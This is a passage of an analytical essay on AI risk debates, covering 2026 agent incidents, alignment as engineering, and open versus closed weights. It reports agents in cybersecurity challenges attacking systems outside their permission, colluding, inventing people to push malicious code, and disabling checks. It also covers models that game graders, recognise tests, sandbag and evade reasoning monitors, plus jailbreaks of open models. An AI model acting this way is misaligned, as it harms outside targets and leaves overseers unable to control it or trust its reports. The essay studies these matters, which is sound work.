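Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own research. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

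The overall rate was 8 per cent, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The 21 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

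### Unintended goals or badly set tasks?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, draws the more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its work.

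Her strongest evidence is that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. OpenAI had instructed them to use only the intended weakness. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. One agent refused because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another declined to do anything that might damage the company's machines, but carried on with the rest of the attack. Amodei's answer to Yudkowsky depends on these commitments, and most of the agents did not keep them. The agents' willingness to help each other is also hard to explain as an effort to complete the assigned task, since helping often did not advance it.

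The other explanation is that OpenAI set bad tasks and isolated the agents poorly. A reader who replied to Cotra suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and that communication and concealment had become useful ways to do it. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what happened in a similar case at AISI "genie behavior", presumably after the folk-tale genies who grant a wish by means the wisher would never have accepted.

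A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and under the formula above, any chance of successful cheating is worth taking on such tasks. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, so their loyalty to one another may have been a trained habit applied in the wrong setting. Greenblatt (2026) adds in his summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to deceive an automated scorer. Cotra herself says that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky.

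AISI's results make it difficult to blame everything on impossible tasks. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe wrongly that they had to go beyond the challenge's limits to solve it. But agents also took unsanctioned action in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. However, nobody had told those agents not to deceive outsiders, and AISI can't be sure when they understood that they were dealing with real people. OpenAI's agents did have a clear rule, but they often had no honest way to succeed. An experiment that gave agents both a clear rule and an honest way to succeed would separate the two explanations much better than either incident does.

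The evidence so far favours something in between. The agents had learned to pursue a passing score so persistently that they broke a rule they knew about. No developer wanted that, so it counts as an unintended goal by the definition above, if a modest one, and makes the second premise hard to deny. But neither incident shows an agent carrying a goal from one task to the next, as Cotra's route to a takeover requires. The best evidence on that point would be how the behaviour arose in training, which OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out of the investigation. If the incidents happened mostly because of bad tasks and weak isolation, solvable tasks and stronger barriers should make them rare. If training has produced agents that prioritise scores and one another over their instructions, those measures would remove what prompted the behaviour but not its underlying cause.

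## Can alignment be solved as ordinary engineering?

The last premise in the argument for serious risk is that ordinary development will not solve alignment before very capable systems arrive. Better tasks and stronger barriers might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and Ng draws no larger lesson from it. "These are engineering problems to be solved," he said at a conference in New Delhi, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). Both sides agree that engineers can fix many faults in AI systems, but they disagree about whether the method that made aeroplanes safe will keep working on systems more capable than the people who test them.

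### What the engineering method needs

Engineers usually make something safe by using it, watching it fail, finding the cause and changing the design, many times over. This works well under four conditions:

1. People can see the failures.
2. People survive the failures, with enough left intact to make repairs.
3. People can measure success, so they know whether a change helped.
4. Fixes hold in new conditions as well as in the ones where engineers tested them.

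People can sometimes create a condition that doesn't exist naturally. Natural gas has no smell, so leaks used to go unnoticed until something ignited them. Gas companies now add a chemical that stinks. A lot of alignment research tries to create the missing conditions for AI. So even if AI doesn't meet one of the conditions today, ordinary engineering may still work if researchers can do this in time.

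### Aeroplanes and hammers

Ng illustrates the method with aviation. Nobody controls aeroplanes perfectly, he said in New Delhi, but engineers kept finding and fixing problems until they could control the planes pretty well, and "we are now in the middle of that process with AI".

Aviation meets the four conditions unusually well. Investigators recover the flight recorders and usually learn what went wrong. A crash kills the people aboard but leaves intact the airlines, factories and regulators that have to prevent the next one. Accidents per million flights is a good measure of success. A wing that works over Delhi will also work over Lima because the physics is the same.

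Even so, fixes sometimes fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software to correct how the plane handled, and in both crashes the software forced the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators grounded the fleet, Boeing changed the software, and the aircraft returned to service. This supports Ng, since the other three conditions let people recover when the fourth failed.

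But the recovery depended on aeroplanes being unable to recognise a test or resist being grounded, and AI developers may not be able to rely on either. Engineers also did not do it alone. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Aviation is a poor example of that, because regulators must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers.

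Ng also compared AI to a hammer, which nobody blames if a person dents a wall with it. He warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". He is right that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did, but that doesn't tell engineers how to prevent a repeat. Unlike a hammer, the agents have behaviour to correct, since they broke a rule that many of them had mentioned in their reasoning.

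### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy's comparison with self-driving cars supports a less optimistic version of the engineering view. He describes improving reliability as a "march of nines", in which each added nine takes about as much work as the last. He says Tesla added two or three during his five years there. At roughly two years per nine, a system that works 90 per cent of the time would need about eight more years to reach 99.999 per cent.

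Each additional nine of reliability is also harder to demonstrate. A system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, so a clean run of that length is good evidence that a system's true failure rate is below one in 1,000. Each further nine requires ten times as many tests.

| Reliability | Failures per million tasks | Clean tests needed for 95 per cent confidence |
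|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 100,000 | about 30 |
| 99 per cent | 10,000 | about 300 |
| 99.9 per cent | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 99.99 per cent | 100 | about 30,000 |
| 99.999 per cent | 10 | about 300,000 |

Running 300,000 tests is far cheaper for software agents than for cars, which favours Ng. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and it doesn't account for how bad a failure would be. A system that is 99.999 per cent reliable has about a 63 per cent probability of failing at least once if it has 100,000 chances to do so. That reliability would be excellent for a car, but could be far too low if a single failure were impossible to recover from.

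Karpathy hasn't said clearly whether he thinks engineers can solve alignment, but he gave Patel an example of a measurement going wrong. Researchers had used one language model to mark another's answers to mathematics problems, and rewarded the second for high marks. The scores suddenly became perfect. The answers began sensibly but then turned into meaningless letters, which the marking model rated as correct. Researchers can teach the marker to reject this nonsense, but Karpathy pointed out that the new marker will have other blind spots.

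A person could spot this failure at a glance. Failures are harder to spot when a system does work that its testers can't judge. An accountant who knows much more than the auditors can hide a theft from them, or make an honest mistake that they don't notice. If the accountant also controls the bank account, the auditors may not find out until the money can't be recovered.

### The Superalignment programme

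In July 2023, OpenAI announced a programme to address this problem, called Superalignment and led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, check that it was aligned, and then use a great deal of computation to have it do most of the alignment research. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods would detect them.

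Its best-known experiment appeared that December in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Collin Burns and colleagues, including Sutskever and Leike. They wanted to know whether people could supervise a model more knowledgeable than themselves. No superhuman model existed, so they had a weak model supervise a strong one.

1. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers to a task. It became a fairly good supervisor that made many mistakes.
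2. They trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
3. They separately trained GPT-4 on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

The team then calculated how much of the gap GPT-4 had closed despite its poor teacher:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scored 60 per cent, the student 75 and the GPT-4 trained on correct answers 90, the student would have recovered half the gap.

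On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the team changed the training to give more weight to its own confident answers where they conflicted with the supervisor's. GPT-4 did worst at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10 per cent without such help. This was the task most relevant to alignment, because developers use such predictions to align chatbots.

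GPT-4 probably did well on the language tasks because it had already learned a lot about them from human writing in pretraining, and the small model's answers mostly showed it what the task was. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that no such writing exists for tasks only a superhuman system can do. They also had the correct answers to check GPT-4's work against, which somebody supervising a superhuman system often wouldn't have.

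OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic. The programme ended too early to show whether its plan would work, but both companies still intend to have AI do much of the alignment research.

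### Sutskever on generalisation and sentient life

By November 2025, Sutskever was describing alignment as largely a problem of generalisation. A system has to learn what people value from a limited number of examples and keep acting on those values in situations the examples didn't cover. He told Patel that both abilities are fragile and asked whether both weaknesses might be cases of unreliable generalisation. If so, the missing principle he is looking for might make AI safer as well as more capable. He added that nobody could yet say what would happen if it were found.

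This idea is hopeful but incomplete. Better generalisation would give a system a better grasp of human values, but a system could understand those values without adopting them, just as a confidence trickster understands honesty well enough to know what his victims expect. Better generalisation might also help the system pursue some other goal more consistently and in more situations. Sutskever would still need a way to make sure that the right goal generalises.

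He did propose the goal of building an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thinks this might be easier than building one that cares only about people, because the AI will itself be sentient. He compares this to human empathy for animals, which he suspects arises because the brain models others with the same machinery it uses to model itself. He thinks things could go well for quite some time if the first several very powerful systems cared in this way.

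Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AI systems, perhaps trillions of them, so a system that cared about all sentient life equally might give people very little weight. Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best aim, but he wanted companies to have it on a short list of ideas. He also said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how. The proposal also assumes that AI will be sentient, which he asserted without argument. Even if it worked, people might lose control to a benevolent system, because one that sincerely cared about sentient life might refuse to let them correct it when it thought they were wrong.

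Sutskever has also moved closer to Ng's method. His company originally planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing products. In the interview, Patel pointed out that aeroplanes became safer mostly because people flew them, noticed failures and corrected them, and Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. This was partly because even people who work on AI struggle to imagine a much more powerful system and need to be shown one. He predicted that companies would become "much more paranoid" about safety once AI began to feel powerful. The alarm that followed the incidents of 2026 suggests he was right.

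Gradual release helps people notice failures while they are still small. It works as long as each new system is only slightly more dangerous than the last and dangerous behaviour appears in ordinary use. A system that behaves well until it has enough access to stop people from correcting it would seem safe at every stage until they could no longer correct it.

### Amodei's case for looking inside

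Amodei thinks people can learn to steer and understand models if they have enough time. His hope rests heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Researchers can identify many of the patterns of activity that correspond to different ideas in a model. They call these patterns features, and can strengthen or weaken them to see how the model's behaviour changes. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

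If it works, interpretability could make misaligned goals easier to detect, as the added smell does for gas leaks. Anthropic tested the idea by giving a model a hidden flaw and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. Some of the successful teams used interpretability, but the training data helped too, so the experiment is stronger evidence that this access helps than that interpretability is enough by itself. The experiment also tested only a flaw that Anthropic had planted, not one that nobody knew about.

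Amodei's other main tool is a written constitution that describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In January 2026, he considered it feasible to train Claude that year to almost never violate the spirit of that document. Later that year, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, which are hard to reconcile with "almost never", even allowing for how unusual the tests were.

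### Values that have to be taught

Hassabis takes a similar view of the aim. He said on *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that he thought AI could learn morality through demonstration and teaching, and that developers should give systems values and guardrails much as one teaches a child. The comparison works only if models extend a moral lesson to new cases as children do, which Sutskever thinks current models do badly.

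Legg told Patel in 2023 that trying to contain a very powerful system was unlikely to succeed, so developers would have to make it ethical from the start. He proposed that the system should list its options before acting, predict their consequences, judge each option against ethical principles and choose the best. It would need a good model of the world, a good understanding of human ethics and sound reasoning. People could then check how it reached a decision as well as what it did. Legg's proposal is one of the more concrete among the seven, but it works only if the reasoning that people read determines the action.

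When Hinton suggested in August 2025 that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, Li told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the matter and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. She doesn't appear to have said whether she thinks engineers can achieve this goal in systems more capable than people.

### How far a lesson spreads

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with Sutskever that the difficulty lies in generalisation. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called it the fundamental challenge of alignment and said that researchers had no satisfactory theory of it and were unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to do the task it was given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts reasonably when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar.

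Developers have two main ways of training the second. They can score a model's actions against written principles during reinforcement learning, or they can use its pretraining to give it a good character and build on that. Pachocki warns that scored training may not carry over to cases it didn't cover. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but attacked computers they had no permission to access. He also warns that a good character can erode when further training rewards a model for reaching very hard goals, because the model learns to twist decent-sounding thoughts into justifications for whatever it is inclined to do.

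Some experiments suggest that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour surprisingly widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work from 2025 in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model became nasty in general, recommending theft as a way to make money and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a follow-up, a model trained on nineteenth-century bird names began to express nineteenth-century opinions about women. Yudkowsky and others took some comfort from these results, because they suggested that a little good training might make a model good in general.

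An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 complicates that hope. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which invited cheating. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, readily cheated on anything that looked like a graded task. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, just as the ordinary model would. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view, it did some of the things it had refused to do.

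So a bad lesson sometimes spreads to everything and sometimes stays within one kind of situation, and nobody can yet predict which. The same uncertainty applies to good lessons, so a repair might reach cases the developers never considered, or only cases like the ones they repaired.

### Tests that models recognise

Ng wants companies to focus on better testing and safeguards, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did so in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. It wrote to one tester, "I think you're testing me", and it generally behaved unusually well after detecting a test.

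Anthropic used interpretability to measure how much the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. It found features for ideas such as fake or suspicious content, which had grown stronger during training, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Interpretability provided evidence here that conversation with the model couldn't. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test simply reminded the model of its principles, and that it wasn't trying to fool anyone.

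OpenAI found the opposite effect in a study of six models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings in a safety test and in comparable real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records and only approximately matched the test.

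A model's interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases in real use. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, a mistake that would make a genuine warning look like a trick.

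Hsu and Arnesen then tested the cause by varying what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose for the test shifted its performance substantially up or down.

These results are reassuring in one respect, since the models were not faking good behaviour during tests. But a raw score means little by itself. Developers can't correct it by adding a fixed number of points, because the gap between tests and real use varies too much between models, and Sonnet 4.5 did better in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so developers could still use the test to rank models, but not to measure how safe each one was.

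Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes the company's concern that a model could do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. It might do so to avoid acting dishonestly, to improve its chances of release, or to escape closer monitoring. In each case, the model would appear to lack the ability. Anthropic also said models might recognise tests more often than its researchers could detect.

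### Is testing losing its value?

*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, takes this much further. It begins by claiming that training gives models unintended goals, which they often go to extremes to achieve, and that being able to overpower humanity would open up new ways of achieving them. Researchers would therefore like to know how a model would behave if nobody could stop it. But the more a model understands about its situation, the less they can learn by staging such an opportunity, because the model will recognise the test and behave well. Scores on alignment tests will keep rising, like scores on every other test. The statement concludes that if models become any more capable, evidence of their good behaviour may stop being trustworthy.

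No amount of good behaviour could count against this argument, which is a reason to be wary of it, though it could still be right. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Developers can address this to some extent by observing models when they don't expect a test and by inspecting their internals. In the Codex records, models mentioned an evaluation in fewer than a quarter of cases, so real use is still a source of fairly natural behaviour. But it rarely gives an agent the chance to overpower anyone, so it is better evidence of how models handle everyday temptations than of what they would do in the situation that worries the researcher.

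Inspecting models' reasoning is also getting harder. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the text a model writes as it thinks. Because developers avoid rewarding or punishing that text, a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki wrote in September that this method was weakening. Models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people and other agents, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Legg's proposal that people check a system's ethical deliberation faces the same difficulty.

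### Automated research and the model OpenAI held back

If people can't keep up, AI systems may have to do much of the checking and repair. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they set out to address. This supports Ng's view that developers can repair known faults, and suggests that they could soon do so quickly and cheaply. But someone had already identified each failure, and automated researchers may still miss faults that nobody has described.

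OpenAI also looks for unknown faults by giving AI auditing agents a lot of computation to search for ways to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae, these agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records without telling the user. OpenAI also described an agent that turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, and it treated the alerts as messages. That looks more like a misunderstanding than a plot, and ordinary engineering should handle such failures well.

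The researcher at OpenAI fears that models may soon bias their advice about alignment, perhaps because they have preferences about how future models will be trained. The researcher also fears that people will gradually stop understanding the research that models do for them. METR found that models were poor at designing evaluations, so their advice could also mislead people unintentionally.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Ng could fairly say that engineers had noticed a fault, kept the model away from customers and released a different one. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI had been trying to fix this type of fault since July,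 and that the next model still had it. GPT-6.2's record in real use will be better evidence of a lasting fix than its test scores.

Some of the people responsible for this work don't think it is going well enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to NDTV Profit. That month, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the board of its foundation. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* quotes him saying the industry, including OpenAI, was not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

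In November, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) relayed an Axios report in which at least 24 sources said researchers couldn't control the most advanced models. One predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Claims from anonymous employees are hard to assess, but Hubinger, Christiano and Pachocki, who are all close to the research, gave their views under their own names. None of them said the problem can't be solved.

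### Which condition each side expects to fail

Ng expects none of the four to fail for long. He treats the incidents of 2026 as failures that people saw, survived and learned from, and so far that is mostly true. Karpathy's comparison with self-driving also depends on the engineering method working, but it implies that the last few nines of reliability will take years. If AI systems improve as fast as Amodei expects, developers may not have those years before a failure becomes too serious to repair.

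Sutskever and Pachocki worry most about whether fixes will hold in new conditions. Amodei is more concerned with detecting failures, which he thinks interpretability can make visible. He has also said that much stronger action should wait for stronger evidence of concrete danger. If the researcher at OpenAI is right that success is becoming impossible to measure, that evidence may never appear, even if the danger is real. Christiano fears a failure that people don't survive, and surviving any number of smaller failures can't rule that out.

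New evidence could still change minds. If agents kept breaking limits after their developers had good reason to think they had fixed the problem, Ng's comparison with aviation would look much weaker. Sutskever and Pachocki would have less to worry about if a model that learned to respect limits in a few kinds of work also respected them in many others, including work where it could gain a lot by cheating and showed no sign of suspecting a test. Amodei's hope would gain the most support if interpretability researchers found a serious flaw in a leading model before the flaw appeared in its behavior.

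## Is openness or concentration the greater danger?

A developer can repair a closed model after release but can't recall weights it has published, which is a good reason to keep them private. But if only one company has a very capable model, that company has a great deal of power over everyone else, and so does any government that can give it orders.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI, despite selling mostly closed models, joined within days, but Anthropic did not. The seven researchers don't divide as neatly as the companies did. "Open" and "concentrated" each have several meanings, and most of the researchers who have spoken on the subject favour openness in one sense and oppose it in another.

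### What people mean by openness and concentration

A developer can be open in at least four ways:

- Open research means publishing how a system works and how its developers trained it.
- Open code means publishing the programs that train or run it.
- Open weights means publishing its trained parameters.
- Open access means letting anyone use it, usually through a website or a paid connection to the developer's computers.

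AI developers often release some parts of their work and withhold others. DeepMind published the research behind Chinchilla, including the scaling formula, but did not release the weights. The code for Karpathy's nanochat is open. OpenAI gave the public access to GPT-4 but disclosed almost nothing about how it trained the model. A company that publishes weights may withhold the training data and code, as NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* points out, so users can run and modify the model but can't rebuild it.

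Concentration of power also covers several different dangers. One is a concentrated market, in which a few companies sell the best models and can overcharge customers or turn them away. Another is a government that controls the strongest systems and can use them against other countries or its own citizens. A third is that a small group inside a company or government uses AI to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that did those jobs would remove that need. Even in a healthy market with five fiercely competing companies, one of them could still attempt a coup.

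Open weights reduce concentration most in the market, because closed developers have to compete with models that anyone can run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared costs on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost $0.28.

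Open weights offer much less protection against a powerful state, which can download the same weights as everyone else and run them on more chips. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that an authoritarian government trained in secret and gave only to its army and secret police. Neither banning open weights nor publishing them would prevent that.

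### Sutskever's emails

The earliest evidence of how any of the seven weighed these dangers comes from emails among OpenAI's founders, which became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever, who largely agreed. He reasoned that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an enormous amount of hardware build the unsafe kind.

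Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was right to share everything for the time being, because it helped with recruitment, but concluded that the company should "start being less open" as it neared its goal. Its name meant only that everyone would share in the benefits of AI once it existed, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI (2024) published these lines along with Musk's reply, "Yup". Because Sutskever feared someone with overwhelming hardware rather than a lone terrorist, his argument against openness was partly an argument about concentrated power.

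He stated that fear directly in September 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to him that these terms would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported. They said OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one. Musk had told them his control would quickly shrink to about a quarter of the votes as the board grew, but they doubted he would give it up once the company was close to success.

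The emails are evidence only of what Sutskever feared about Musk and Hassabis, not of what either man intended. In them, he wanted to divide control within the company so that no single person could decide what happened to AGI, and he did not suggest publishing it. That remedy failed a test in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had the formal power to remove him but could not keep him out once employees and investors took his side.

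In March 2023, Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. He said that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, open-sourcing it made no sense, and he predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. This was less of a reversal than it sounded, because he had already planned in 2016 for OpenAI to become less open. The letter of July 2026 shows that his prediction has not come true so far.

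Karpathy raised a different objection in a January 2018 email to Musk, when he was working at Tesla. He thought OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to compete with Google, and that if it kept publishing its research anyway, it might be helping Google for free, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a much larger scale. This complicates the case for openness as a defence against concentration, since whoever has the most computing power gains the most from a published idea when computing power is scarce.

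### The case against publishing weights

The argument against open weights has three premises:

1. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.
2. People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. A sufficiently capable model without safeguards would let a few people do mass harm that they couldn't do otherwise.

This argument implies that developers should not publish the weights of a model that capable. It doesn't apply to weaker models, which Amodei doesn't want to restrict. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that open-source AI was beneficial in most scientific fields and that the open models of the day posed limited risks. He also said that after an uncontrolled release, the matter was "entirely out of your hands". In his July 2026 statement, he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated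 a ban. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine whether the open ones are more dangerous.

Hassabis also worries that open models could be misused. He told Patel in early 2024 that he had long supported open research, but that people who wanted to open-source everything hadn't explained how to stop criminals or rogue states from repurposing powerful general systems. Legg does not appear to have taken a clear public position on open weights.

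Few people dispute the first premise, but a sceptic can reply that closed weights aren't secure either, since a spy might steal them or an employee might leak them. Amodei takes this risk seriously enough to want legal security standards for advanced developers. Still, a thief usually has reasons to keep stolen weights private, whereas publication gives them to everyone. The sceptic can also say that old weights become harmless as defenders catch up. This is often true of software, where a repaired flaw is no use to an attacker, but much less true of biology, because nobody can quickly fix a weakness in the human immune system.

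People also trick closed models past their safeguards, which is the usual objection to the second premise. But the developer of a closed model may notice, ban the user and improve the safeguard. AISI explains that developers lose these options permanently when they release the weights. The remaining safeguard is mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and people with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because when the model refused a task, they asked again a few times until it complied. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, helped testers develop attacks without refusing.

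Developers may find safeguards that still work after a model is published. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which might let a developer confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a network and leave that part out of the release. If this method worked well, the second premise would not hold for the removed knowledge, although a determined user could try to teach it to the model again.

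*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* turns the premise into a criticism of Amodei, arguing that his January 2026 essay relied on defences, such as Claude's constitution, that do nothing about other developers' open models. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic's care protects the public only until somebody publishes a model as capable as its own. Amodei's July statement partly answers this by acknowledging that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it has no interest in AI-designed biological weapons either.

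### How much do models help people do harm?

The argument depends most on the third premise, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 million people can run a model, and one in 10 million of them, or ten people, would try to start an epidemic. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding unaided, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1 per cent. If the model raises each person's chance to one in 100, it becomes nearly 10 per cent. The number of malicious people is the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the model's help.

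Researchers tried to measure this for biology in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the AI models of the time or only the internet, and gave them laboratory tasks similar to the steps for reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

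The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they gave no help at all. Those percentages amount to only four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one step, or about the models of late 2026.

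AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a novice with excellent written advice can still contaminate a cell culture. But the advice is now much better than it was in the trial, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

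The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before the update reaches users, so for a while anyone can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce. A closed model might do the same for someone who got past its safeguards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of openness, but it shows that an ability many criminals would pay for is already available in a model that its developer can't withdraw.

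In their July letter, the companies claim that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. That could well become true for Firefox, whose makers can use the same models to find flaws first and send out fixes faster. Amodei doubts that it holds for biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. Both claims could be right in their own fields, which is a good argument for testing models field by field before release.

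### The case against concentration

The argument for keeping powerful AI open also has three premises:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI controls much of what people learn and, eventually, a great deal of economic and military power.
2. Dominant companies can use safety rules to shut out rivals.
3. Outsiders who can examine a model find faults that its developer has missed.

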